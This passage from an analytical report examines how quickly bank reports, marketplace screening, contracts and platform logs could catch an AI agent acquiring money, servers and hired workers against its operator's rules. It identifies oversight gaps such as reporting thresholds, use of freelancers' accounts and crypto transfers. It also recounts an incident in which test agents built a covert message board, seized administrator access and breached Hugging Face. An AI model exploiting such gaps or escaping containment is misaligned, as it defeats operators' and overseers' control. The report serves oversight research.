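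Timing gives better evidence of automation. One MCP account posted 20 offers under three display names, including "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds between offers. An API account posted nine with a median gap of 43 seconds. Among all programmatic offers, 41.8% of the gaps were shorter than a minute, compared with 16.7% for browser offers. Some offers also told workers to send results to an internet address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a person writing the offer by hand would probably have noticed.

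Mehta and Deshkumar then asked whether simple screening could have caught the worst offers. Two people read all 303 and marked those they considered abusive, such as requests to create email accounts in bulk or to impersonate someone in job interviews. The researchers wrote seven rules that look for:

- requests to create accounts
- shared passwords
- payment or contact outside the site
- help with login codes
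- impersonation or demands for confidentiality
- many places at a low price
- paid follows on social media

The rules flagged 52 offers (17.2%), and the readers had marked 51 of them as abusive. The paper's figure of fewer than 2% false positives comes from the one mistake in 52 flags (1.9%).

The rules would probably do worse on other offers. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the offers, tested them on the same offers, and did not count flags on obvious tests or spam as mistakes. Their list of abuse types also contains 35 cases, while their evaluation of the rules contains 51. They acknowledge that a poster could evade the rules by rewording a request or splitting a large offer into smaller ones.

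In a later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) used handwritten keyword rules to find offers that asked workers to prove their identity. The rules caught only 10.4% of the offers that human readers put in that group. The seven abuse rules have a different purpose, so this figure can't be applied to them, but it is a reason not to trust keyword matches on offers that nobody has read.

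An AI trying to acquire resources could offer someone $60 to receive a computer, plug it in and send a photograph. This offer would trigger none of the seven rules, because nothing in it looks like fraud. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, argues that filters on these marketplaces must consider combinations of harmless-looking steps. It also cautions that other researchers need to repeat the RentAHuman measurements on other sites and at other times before anyone generalises about how common abuse is.

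A rule that screens offers before they appear needs almost no time for detection or response, so it can work where a weekly review would be far too slow. RentAHuman seems to have had no such rule in February. According to Mehta and Deshkumar, offers seeking 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up for as long as their posters wanted.

### Fast offers and slow work

Posting an offer takes seconds, but the work takes longer and may never get done. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reports that a $40 offer to collect a parcel in San Francisco drew 30 applicants and was still unfinished two days later. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises two days that Reece Rogers, a reporter for *WIRED*, spent looking for work on the site. No agent contacted him, even at $5 an hour. He then accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each and took a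 taxi to collect them. He learned on the way that the meeting place had changed, and the flyers were not ready when he arrived.

The larger counts also suggest that little work was getting done. Mehta and Deshkumar say in one part of their paper that people had filled 0.8% of advertised places, but other figures in the paper imply about 2.4%. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of the 981 listings that YeckehZaare collected on 31 May. A cancelled listing does not prove that a worker failed, because the requester might have found help elsewhere or lost interest. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, gives a more favourable figure from one of the site's founders, who said in March that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs.

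Many of the offers may have been publicity. Every task Rogers tried turned out to be advertising for an AI start-up, and Wilkins, in *Boss Moves*, quotes him calling the site part of a "circular AI hype machine". Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that holding up a sign in public had become the typical job. Gadget Review says the sign-holding job was a contest in which only three people got paid. YeckehZaare removed 202 of his 981 records because they were promotional posts, offers of services or listings that asked nobody to do anything.

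These reports make it doubtful that agents have yet hired many people for purposes of their own, but they are weaker evidence that hiring will stay slow. Becher counted more than 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 open tasks, or about 50 people for every task, so hiring was not slow for lack of workers. Disorganised employers, poor pay and a new website were more likely causes, and an agent that wrote clear instructions and paid promptly could avoid all three. It would still have to wait for the worker to travel and do the job, but the wait can be short for a small errand. One MCP offer, from an account named "Clawdia", was for someone to bring a cold drink to a particular door in Barcelona at 19:30 the same day.

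Hired work leaves many records, but the most detailed ones often go to the AI agent that ordered the work. Of the 779 real task listings in YeckehZaare's sample, 37.1% asked for photographs as proof and 30.9% asked for proof of the worker's identity. In Becher's account of the system, workers upload a time-stamped or geotagged photograph for the agent to review. The site might also keep a copy.

By May, unlike in February, some listings carried an agent or bot label. YeckehZaare found 71 of them on RentAHuman, under 19 display names, and one on a smaller site. Of these 72 listings, 75.0% involved action in the physical world, compared with 44.7% of listings with a human label. He treats such differences as hypotheses because users or the site supplied the labels and he chose his main comparison after seeing the data.

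### Contracts and deliveries

The shop's agent could order its equipment from a web page or agree a supply contract with a dealer. Besides the payment record, a contract can provide the names of the parties, what the goods are for and when they will arrive. The stated purpose could expose a mismatch, such as a shirt seller buying specialised servers. The delivery date shows how much time remains to intervene. If the agent signs on day 20 for delivery on day 30, someone who reads the contract at once knows that a halt must take effect within 10 days.

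The parties write the contract themselves, so it may be false or use a vague term such as "office equipment". The named buyer could be a hired worker or a newly registered company, and the dealer would have little reason to ask who gave the order. On RentAHuman, the hiring party is unclear even when nobody is hiding anything. JURIST notes that the site describes agents that "hire" workers, which avoids the question of whether the agreement binds the developer, the account holder or the site itself.

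Contracts also tend to go unread. The buyer and the seller each keep a copy, and normally no outside body receives one. A bank that suspects a crime may have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), but a dealer who sells servers to a seemingly ordinary customer usually has nothing to report. Once the invoice is paid, the dealer has no further interest in the contract. People usually reread a contract because of a dispute about late payment, late delivery or faulty goods. An agent that pays on time may never cause a dispute, and a dispute about faulty goods arises only after delivery, when it is too late to stop the acquisition.

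A company can have someone check a purchase earlier by requiring a second signature above a set sum. This is customary, but American law does not require it for ordinary purchases. Under the E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party being bound. Two companies could therefore let their software agree on terms in seconds.

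Cryptocurrency offers a version that needs even less trust. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, the shared record behind a cryptocurrency, that can hold money and release it when a condition is met. Marino and Juels explain that it can effectively guarantee payment once goods have been delivered, and that in most cases nobody can change the program once it is on the blockchain. This removes one of the main causes of dispute, and the payments need no stated purpose.

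Physical constraints matter most at delivery, because somebody has to load the equipment, drive it to an address, and usually unpack and connect it. But an agent that doesn't need its own hardware can avoid this wait by renting computing power from machines already running in a data centre.

### Which waits would survive automation?

| Route | Must a person act? | Wait | Cause of the wait | Record and holder |
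|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Someone must lend a name; bank staff may only handle exceptions | Varies by bank | Law requires the check; habit decides much of its length | Application and payments, held by the bank |
| Crypto wallet | No | Almost none | None | Transfers on a public ledger, copied across the network |
| Company registration | Yes, a named director | Usually 24 hours online in Britain | Law requires the person; habit decides much of the processing time | Directors and address, on the public register |
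| Server rental | Often not | Minutes if automated | Mostly habit | Account, invoices and usage logs, held by the provider |
| Freelance hiring | Yes, the worker | Seconds to post; one errand was still undone after two days | Physics for the errand; habit for choosing a worker | Offer and messages, held by the marketplace; proof, sent to the poster |
| Supply contract | Not necessarily | Whatever the parties allow | Habit | Parties, purpose and delivery date, held by buyer and seller |
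| Physical delivery | Yes, at present | Depends on distance and stock | Physics | Order and delivery record, held by seller and courier |

The legal requirements protect less than they could because an agent can satisfy them once and reuse the result. If it takes ten days to find a person who will act as a company director, that search delays the agent's first purchase but not its second. Delivery delays recur with each new machine.

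In the invented schedule, the chance of a halt can depend heavily on delays that exist only out of habit. Suppose the agent still needs 2 days to open an account, 5 to receive money and 10 to get its equipment delivered, but rents servers instantly and hires a worker in one day. It then finishes on day 18 instead of day 30. If D + R is 12 days, only the account record leaves enough time, and the chance of a halt falls from 35% to 10%. If D + R is 8 days, the first four records still leave enough time, and the chance stays at 48%, because the 10-day wait for delivery is long enough for monitors to respond.

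### Do the people in the chain notice?

North Korean IT workers who took remote jobs at American companies are a close human parallel to AI agents. They too needed names, bank accounts and equipment, and they relied on people inside the United States to provide them. In July 2025 a court sentenced one of these helpers, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023, used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company.

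Employers posted laptops to Chapman's home, where she kept them running so that the workers abroad appeared to be in the country. When investigators searched the house in October 2023, they took more than 90 laptops, and her notes showed which company and identity went with each. Couriers had recorded the parcels, banks had recorded the wages, and every employer had a personnel file. But each employer could see only its own laptop, and the address probably looked like any other employee's home.

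In a December 2024 indictment, the Justice Department alleged an even longer scheme, in which 14 North Koreans working for two companies generated at least $88 million over about six years. The 30 days in the shop example are very short by comparison.

Prosecutions give a skewed picture because they leave out schemes that nobody has found and applicants whom employers turned away. The Justice Department said that workers in the Chapman scheme generally failed to get jobs at US government agencies, so some people evidently did notice. Still, the scheme lasted three years and involved 309 companies, which shows that many organisations can hold records of a scheme for years without anyone stopping it.

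A hired worker may notice something odd without being able to judge what it means. An agent offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office. He hesitated, and the agent sent him ten messages within 24 hours. He found this off-putting and could decline, but he could not check who was behind the agent or what else it had ordered. One worker's refusal also does little to hinder the agent when dozens of others have applied.

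In July 2026, during test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a software project. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected it. Maintainers routinely review other people's code before it is added, so the rejection was enough to stop the agent, and the maintainer didn't have to file a report or persuade anyone else.

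One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code, especially when they are tired or have hundreds of submissions to read. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes experiments that plant an error, check whether a person finds it, and measure how the results change with fatigue and the number of agents the person supervises. The same method could test bank clerks, equipment dealers and hired workers, for example by placing a suspicious order and recording who questions it and how long that takes.

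## How soon can bank reports lead to a halt?

A bank is the outsider most likely to notice the shop's agent, because it holds the account, sees the payments and is legally required to report certain suspicions. Suppose the agent has received $6,000 by day 7, most of it from one payer, and the bank's monitoring software flags the latest transfer as unusual for a new shirt seller. Several people must act before that alert can lead to a freeze, and most of them have no deadline.

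### From an alert to a freeze

The alert goes first to an analyst, who compares the transfer with the account application and the other payments. If she finds an ordinary explanation, she closes the case. In October 2025, four banking regulators and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US financial intelligence unit, clarified in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* that a bank doesn't have to document a decision not to report. If it chooses to, a short statement will usually do. A colleague who gets another alert about the same shop three weeks later may therefore find little record of the first one.

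If the analyst finds grounds for suspicion, the bank has 30 calendar days to file a SAR, counted from when it first detected facts that may justify a report. A bank that has not identified a suspect can take another 30 days to look for one, but the OCC, which supervises national banks, does not allow a bank to report more than 60 days after initial detection.

The filing deadline is counted from detection rather than from the payment, so it doesn't limit how long a payment can go unnoticed. The software's alert may not count as detection, since an unexamined alert may not amount to facts that could justify a report. If the analyst examines the alert on day 12 and finds it suspicious, the bank can file as late as day 42, or day 72 if it has no suspect, and the agent's equipment will already have arrived on day 30.

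Filing a report does not stop any payments, so the agent can go on paying for servers. The bank submits the report electronically, and FinCEN confirms within 48 hours that it has entered the database. Investigators can then find it by searching, but there is no deadline for anyone to read it. An investigator who does read it may want more records from the bank, and will usually need a court order to freeze the account. She may prefer to leave the account open and trace where the money goes.

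In this example, D is 5 days, from the transfer on day 7 to the analyst's finding on day 12. R includes up to 30 days for filing, up to 2 for processing, and however long the investigator and the court take. Even if the investigator and the court took no time, D + R could reach 37 days. The earliest record in the shop's schedule, the account application, leaves only 28 days, so in that case the chance of a halt would be zero.

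A bank can file sooner than it has to. If it took 5 days to file instead of 30, the report would be in the database 12 days after the transfer. The agent has to be stopped within 23 days of the transfer, so the investigator would have less than 11 days to find the report, understand it and get the account frozen.

### Suspicion that continues

In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Under the October 2025 answers, a bank does not have to review the customer separately after each report, although many people in the industry had come to believe that it did. The bank may rely on its ordinary monitoring if that monitoring is reasonably designed.

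FinCEN also sets out a timeline for banks that still choose to follow the older suggestion:

| Event | Suspect identified | No suspect identified |
|---|---|---|
| Bank detects the facts | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Bank files the first report | Day 30 | Day 60 |
| 90-day period ends | Day 120 | Day 150 |
| Bank files a report on continuing activity | Day 150 | Day 180 |

A payment made on day 31, just after the first report, might therefore go unreported to FinCEN for 119 days, until day 150. This pace is far too slow to stop an agent that needs a month. It may suit a criminal investigation that takes years, and banks generally have to keep copies of their reports for five years.

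### Breaches that banks need not report

A US bank has to report a suspicious transaction only if it involves at least $5,000, either alone or combined with others. The shop's agent could therefore spend eight times its $500 cap and stay below the threshold. Banks may report smaller sums voluntarily, but they have little reason to look for them. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they seem suspicious, but a software agent is unlikely to handle cash.

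In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), banks would give more attention to higher-risk customers and less to lower-risk ones. FinCEN also accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction and that an effective programme need not prevent every minor one. This makes sensible use of a limited number of analysts, but a new shirt seller with modest takings would probably count as low risk.

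Reporting laws also cover suspected crime rather than breaches of an operator's instructions. If the agent sells shirts honestly through an account it was told not to open, the money is not the proceeds of crime and the bank may have nothing to report. A false statement on the account application, however, could itself be an offence. Some firms don't yet have to report at all. *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs* (Bolter, 2026) explains that the duty will not apply to certain US investment advisers until January 2028.

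### Stopping the money before anyone investigates

A bank can act without waiting for an investigator. Account agreements commonly allow it to refuse a suspicious payment or close an account, so R can be as short as the time an analyst takes to reach someone with that authority. The risk of cutting off an honest business gives the bank a reason to ask questions first.

The bank must not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). But Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs* reports that US regulators have said banks may discuss possible fraud with a customer, as long as they don't reveal the report. If the shop's agent opened the account in the company's name, one phone call to the owner could end the acquisition, because she knows she forbade it.

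In Britain, a firm that suspects it is about to handle the proceeds of crime can ask the UK Financial Intelligence Unit (UKFIU), part of the National Crime Agency, for consent to proceed. The firm suspends the transaction while it waits for a decision. Consent gives the firm a defence if prosecutors later accuse it of money laundering, so the request is called a "defence against money laundering" (DAML).

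Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the UKFIU has seven working days to reply, and the firm may treat silence as consent. A refusal blocks the transaction for a further 31 calendar days, which gives investigators time to seek a court order over the money. A court can extend this period in stages by up to 186 days. Most decisions come well within the seven-day limit. CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary by a regulator of lawyers, gives an average of 2.8 days for the year to March 2025. The average was 3.11 days the year before, according to AAT Comment, an accountancy news site.

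An agent can keep spending during the 30 days an American bank takes to file a report, but a British firm holds the payment while it waits for consent, so delay there lengthens P, the time the agent still needs. The hold covers only that transaction, and an agent with a second account could pay from that one.

### How many reports lead to action?

British firms filed 866,616 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to March 2025. IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) counts only 57,666 of them, or 6.7%, as requests for consent, in which firms ask officials to decide on a payment.

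The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that the requests led to 2,048 measures against assets, such as account freezing orders. That is about one measure for every 28 requests, so most of the payments probably went ahead. The measures covered a record £382.6 million, of which one request accounted for more than £103 million. Without that request, the total would have been under £280 million, close to the £272.6 million that the UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 Outcomes Progress Report* gives for the year to March 2023.

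Some types of firm use consent requests much more than others. The figures below come from the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* and cover reports made through the agency's new portal, which received 98% of the total. Firms choose their own category.

| Type of firm | SARs filed | Requests for consent | Requests as a share of SARs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with a full licence | 508,817 | 26,118 | 5.1% |
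| Electronic money and payments | 141,457 | 9,723 | 6.9% |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | 14,153 | 107 | 0.8% |
| Solicitors | 2,189 | 1,286 | 58.7% |
| Dealers in high-value goods | 336 | 265 | 78.9% |
| IT and software | 46 | 12 | 26.1% |

A solicitor or a dealer often has one large purchase to consider and can hold it back. Cryptocurrency exchanges almost never ask for consent, perhaps because the transfer has usually gone through by the time anyone becomes suspicious. This system covers little of an acquisition, as the 46 reports from IT and software firms illustrate. A company that rents out servers would probably belong in that group, and most such companies have no duty to monitor their customers for money laundering.

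It is harder to say how many ordinary reports anyone uses. The UK government's analysis connects SARs with 36% of the value of the assets that authorities denied to suspects in the year to March 2023. This shows that SARs are useful in some large cases, but the percentage measures money and could be the same even if most reports went unread. By May 2026, more than 1,600 officials were using the National Crime Agency's new service for searching SARs, according to the agency (National Crime Agency, 2026). At last year's volume, that is about 540 new reports a year per user, although other officials had not yet switched.

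Nobody is likely to be investigating a new online shop run by an AI agent, so it matters whether a report can start an investigation or only help one already under way. Encouragingly, the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* shows that refusals of consent where there had been no earlier investigation rose by 61% in the year to March 2024.

American firms file several million suspicious activity reports (SARs) a year, but there is less evidence on how the reports are used. A 2020 American law listed greater openness about law enforcement's use of them as one area for reform. Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) notes that FinCEN's April 2026 proposal does not address this.

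### Recalling a transfer

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) runs a faster process for fraudulent transfers. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how it works within the United States. The victim asks her own bank to recall the money and files a complaint with IC3. If the case meets the criteria, an FBI team sends the details to a contact at the bank that received the transfer and asks it to freeze the account. If the money has already moved to another bank and the team knows which one, it can ask that bank as well.

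The team used the process in 3,900 incidents in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Banks froze $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.16 billion that thieves tried to take. The rate was 61% for domestic transfers and about 52% for international ones, which I calculated by subtracting the domestic amounts from the totals.

These rates are shares of the money, not of the cases, and the cases were a select group. IC3 received just over a million complaints that year, and the team used the process in about 0.4% of them. The average attempted theft was nearly $300,000, about 600 times the shop agent's cap.

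The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence", since a bank can freeze only what is still in the account. Its totals don't show how quickly the success rate falls as victims delay, but one of its cases suggests that it also matters whom they contact. In August 2025, some home buyers sent $449,000 to a thief impersonating their attorneys. The buyers told their own bank, and the real attorneys tried to reach the receiving bank but couldn't. When the FBI team made the request, the receiving bank replied that the full amount was still there and on hold.

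Earlier action against an account can also shorten D. In March 2025 the team had a bank freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. The next month a similar fraud led an Oregon city government to send more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to check the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the transfer.

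The process would work well against an agent that took money from its operator's account, provided the operator noticed quickly. It would work much less well against the shop's agent, because customers who paid for shirts and received them would not complain. Even people who are losing money often don't know it. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being defrauded.

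Many fast transfers can also overwhelm a recall. When criminals take over a customer's account, they may send 50 or more transfers at once to accounts at several banks, and each of those accounts needs its own freeze.

### How long human fraud lasts

An AI agent that breaks its operator's rules resembles a dishonest employee, and there is good evidence on how long dishonest employees go undetected. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, studies fraud by people against their employers. Its 2026 report covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries, according to Dean Dorton's *ACFE's 2026 Report to the Nations Highlights Ongoing Fraud Risks for Organizations* (2026).

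The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* (2026) reports that a third lasted less than six months and 5% lasted more than five years. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years.

These durations are close to what a constant chance of detection would produce. With a median of 12 months, an undetected fraud would have about a 5.6% chance of coming to light each month. Roughly 29% of frauds would then last less than six months, and 3% more than five years. At that rate, the chance of detecting the shop's agent during its 30 days would be

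1 − 0.5^(30/365) = 5.5%

This rough estimate is probably generous, because the ACFE's cases include only frauds that somebody eventually found, and detection on day 29 would leave one day to respond. But an operator can log everything an agent does through its tools, which few employers could do with a bookkeeper.

The way these frauds are detected is also discouraging. Accounting Today's *Organizations lose 5% to fraud each year* reports that 43% of detections followed a tip. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips are almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audits, the next most common method, and that 55% of tips come from employees. Employee tips therefore uncovered about a quarter of all the frauds.

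An AI agent may have no colleagues who could notice anything. It also lacks the habits that give people away. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) lists warning signs such as unusual closeness to a supplier and refusal to take holidays, and the second doesn't apply to software. The worker who unpacks the equipment could still report something odd if she knew whom to tell. But CFO Brew notes that only 24% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees have a hotline for tips, so a small online shop probably wouldn't have one.

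Organisations seldom recover all their money after late detection. They recovered none of it in 56% of the cases and all of it in only 15%.

### Who is the customer when an agent pays?

A SAR names people, and the obvious person to name is the account holder. In the FBI's Missouri case, the owner of the account that received the $1.3 million was also a victim. Someone had drawn him into an overpayment scam and told him to send $1 million of the money to Hong Kong. An accurate report about his account would have named the wrong person.

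The shop's agent could use a freelancer's account in the same way. The freelancer may believe she is collecting payments for an ordinary shop, and if a bank analyst calls, she will give a truthful and reassuring answer. If the analyst reports her anyway, an investigator still has to find out who hired her, ask the marketplace who posted the job, and trace the poster's account to an operator who may not know about any of it. Each inquiry adds to R.

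Identity and anti-money-laundering rules don't settle whom a bank should treat as its customer when an AI agent controls the account. In *SoK*, a survey of security problems in commerce by AI agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that these rules assume a human account holder. The customer might be whoever deployed the agent, the company that supplied the model, or the developer of the software around it. They warn that criminals could exploit this uncertainty by passing money through a chain of agents.

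Their own answer, developed for cryptocurrency services, is to divide the duties. Whoever deploys an agent would prove their identity at the start, and a digital identifier would tie the agent to that person. The company running the infrastructure would monitor transactions and file reports. The agent would count as an automated process with no legal standing. A report could then name the person best placed to switch the agent off. The scheme would do little about an agent that skips registration and uses a freelancer's account.

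In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, a December 2025 opinion piece, financial consultant Gorelov suggests that existing law might already require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. He also says that banks designed their monitoring around human habits, which honest customers who use agents will not follow. In his example, a customer asks an assistant to check her balance every day and move anything above $2,000 into savings. The transfers are harmless, but monitoring software may treat them as abnormal because they are frequent and automatic.

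To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a bank has 100,000 customers and its software flags 1% of them each month, which makes 1,000 alerts. If 10,000 customers start using agents and the software flags 10% of that group, the bank gets 1,000 alerts from the agent users and 900 from the others, nearly double the original total with no increase in crime. Analysts then take longer to reach each alert, so D grows. The bank could make the software less sensitive to automated payments, but then the shop's agent would be less likely to trigger an alert.

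### Which acquisitions could a bank interrupt?

| Route | What D includes | What R includes | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US report alone | Time until an analyst recognises suspicious facts; no fixed limit | Up to 30 days to file, or 60 without a suspect; up to 2 to process; then the investigator and the court | Acquisitions lasting many months |
| Bank's own refusal or closure | The same | Possibly less than a day | Further payments from that account |
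| UK consent request | The same | Payment waits from the request; decisions average 2.8 days | The pending payment, if officials refuse |
| FBI recall | Time until a victim notices | Complaint, contact with the receiving bank, freeze | Stolen money that has not moved out of reach |
| Tips and audits | Median of 12 months in human fraud | Internal investigation and dismissal | Long-running schemes |

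For the shop's agent, only the bank's own action is fast enough. If D is 5 days and the bank closes the account a day later, its response to the day 7 transfer takes effect on day 13. The agent has finished renting its servers by day 10, but on day 13 it has not yet hired the worker or received the equipment. Using the invented chances from the earlier schedule, 10% for the account application and 20% for the payments, the bank has a 28% chance of catching the agent in time.

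That estimate assumes the agent keeps its money in the account. If it has moved the money into a cryptocurrency wallet by day 13, or spread it over several banks by instant payment, closing the account will not stop the later purchases. A bank has a much better chance of stopping an agent that needs months, pays for everything from one account, and spends enough to attract an analyst's attention. An agent training a large model on rented computers might fit that description, but one renting a single extra server would not.

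## Have platform logs exposed AI agents in time?

The company running an AI agent can record almost everything the agent does, while a bank sees only the payments that pass through it. A platform log is a list of events that software records automatically. Each entry typically includes the time, the account that acted, what it tried to do and whether it succeeded. In the running case, the shop owner's software could log every web page the agent opens and every form it submits.

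An alert is a message that software sends to a person when a log entry, or a pattern of entries, matches a rule or looks unusual. The log entry appears within moments of the action, but D keeps running until a reviewer recognises what the entry shows. If an entry triggers no alert, it goes unread until somebody has a reason to search for it.

Reading every log entry is rarely practical. If the shop's agent takes one action every 10 seconds, its log grows by 8,640 entries a day. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each gets through 5,760 in an eight-hour shift, so she falls behind even with one agent. A rule that flags one entry in a thousand would send her about nine alerts a day, but those alerts would have to include the forbidden actions. The agent's job involves filling in web forms, so the entry for a forbidden bank application may look much like the entry for a new advertisement.

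### A duty to keep logs, with no deadline for reading them

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Both the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

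Most of these duties were supposed to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force that July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

The Act sets a minimum time for keeping logs but no deadline for reading them. Organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it, and suppliers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. But the 15 days start only once the supplier is aware of the incident, as with the 30 days a US bank has to file a suspicious activity report.

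An agent that runs a small online shop probably wouldn't count as high-risk in any case. The Act also largely excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market, and nearly all known cases of agents taking resources without permission come from research and testing.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case began in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI was training and testing agents on machines that were supposed to have little or no internet access. The agents could get software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, an agent first wrote a file of its own to this service on 20 April. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added more, turning the service into an unplanned message board.

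In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Some of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents keep using the service through June |
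| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts staff to agents scanning the internal network | Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert, after heavy agent activity has made Artifactory crash; staff find that agents have gained administrator control of it | Staff rebuild the service, cancel credentials and block the known routes; tests resume on 7 July |
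| 11–13 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its real users | The tests continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown attacker has broken in | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A third alert, about unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
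| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI connects the two incidents, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test |

The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, 14 days after the June alert. We need a value for R to judge whether that was long enough. OpenAI's response in July provides three, depending on what counts as stopped. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July. OpenAI took until 23 July, or about 4 days, to shut down all work with the family of research models that was mainly responsible. One more copy turned up later, and OpenAI shut it down on 29 July, 10 days after the alert.

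| Starting point | Time left before the breach | Enough if R is 6 hours? | 4 days? | 10 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation of about 26 May | About 45 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alert of 27 June | About 14 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alert of 5 July | Just over 5 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| First internet access after the rebuild, 8 July (no alert) | Just over 3 days | Yes | No | No |
| Alert of 19 July | None; 8 days too late | No | No | No |

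The June alert was therefore usable, meaning that it came from a record made while there was still time to stop the run. Monitoring software had detected the activity, and staff had correctly traced it to the agents, but they misjudged how serious it was and let the run continue. Oak Ridge National Laboratory distinguishes detection from assessment at nuclear sites, and here the failure was in assessment. The staff on call may have seen no reason to intervene because people expect an agent to probe networks during a hacking test.

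But stopping that one run might not have been enough. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and closed the routes the agents had used. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 on 6 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, agents had reached the internet again, and that day they also set up a new message board. Some of them ran on a model that had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI had repaired the service without finding out why its agents kept trying to get out, so the repair only interrupted them.

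People in different parts of OpenAI also knew different things. One team had seen the message board in May and the June responders had seen it too, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate its significance in early July. The shop's records are scattered among a bank, a courier and a marketplace, whereas OpenAI held all of its own records and still failed to put them together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of them could have led to an earlier response.

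OpenAI discovered the breach after its monitoring tool flagged a different attack, which agents were carrying out on OpenAI's own systems by 19 July. While cleaning up, responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service during its own investigation. The connection became clear once the companies compared their evidence. OpenAI had been in touch with Hugging Face on 17 July, so comparing evidence then might have saved three days.

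### What the agents did while people were responding

Five and a half hours is a quick response for a Sunday, but the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, just two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. By the time staff began stopping the runs, the agents had also taken control of one of the underlying machines and created an administrator account.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find worrying behaviour. If staff can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the runs would have paused at about 13:03 on 19 July, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets. The rule also makes pausing the default, whereas in June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

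OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That would be enough time for a response that takes six hours. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident in detail, and the June alert had given staff two weeks to respond.

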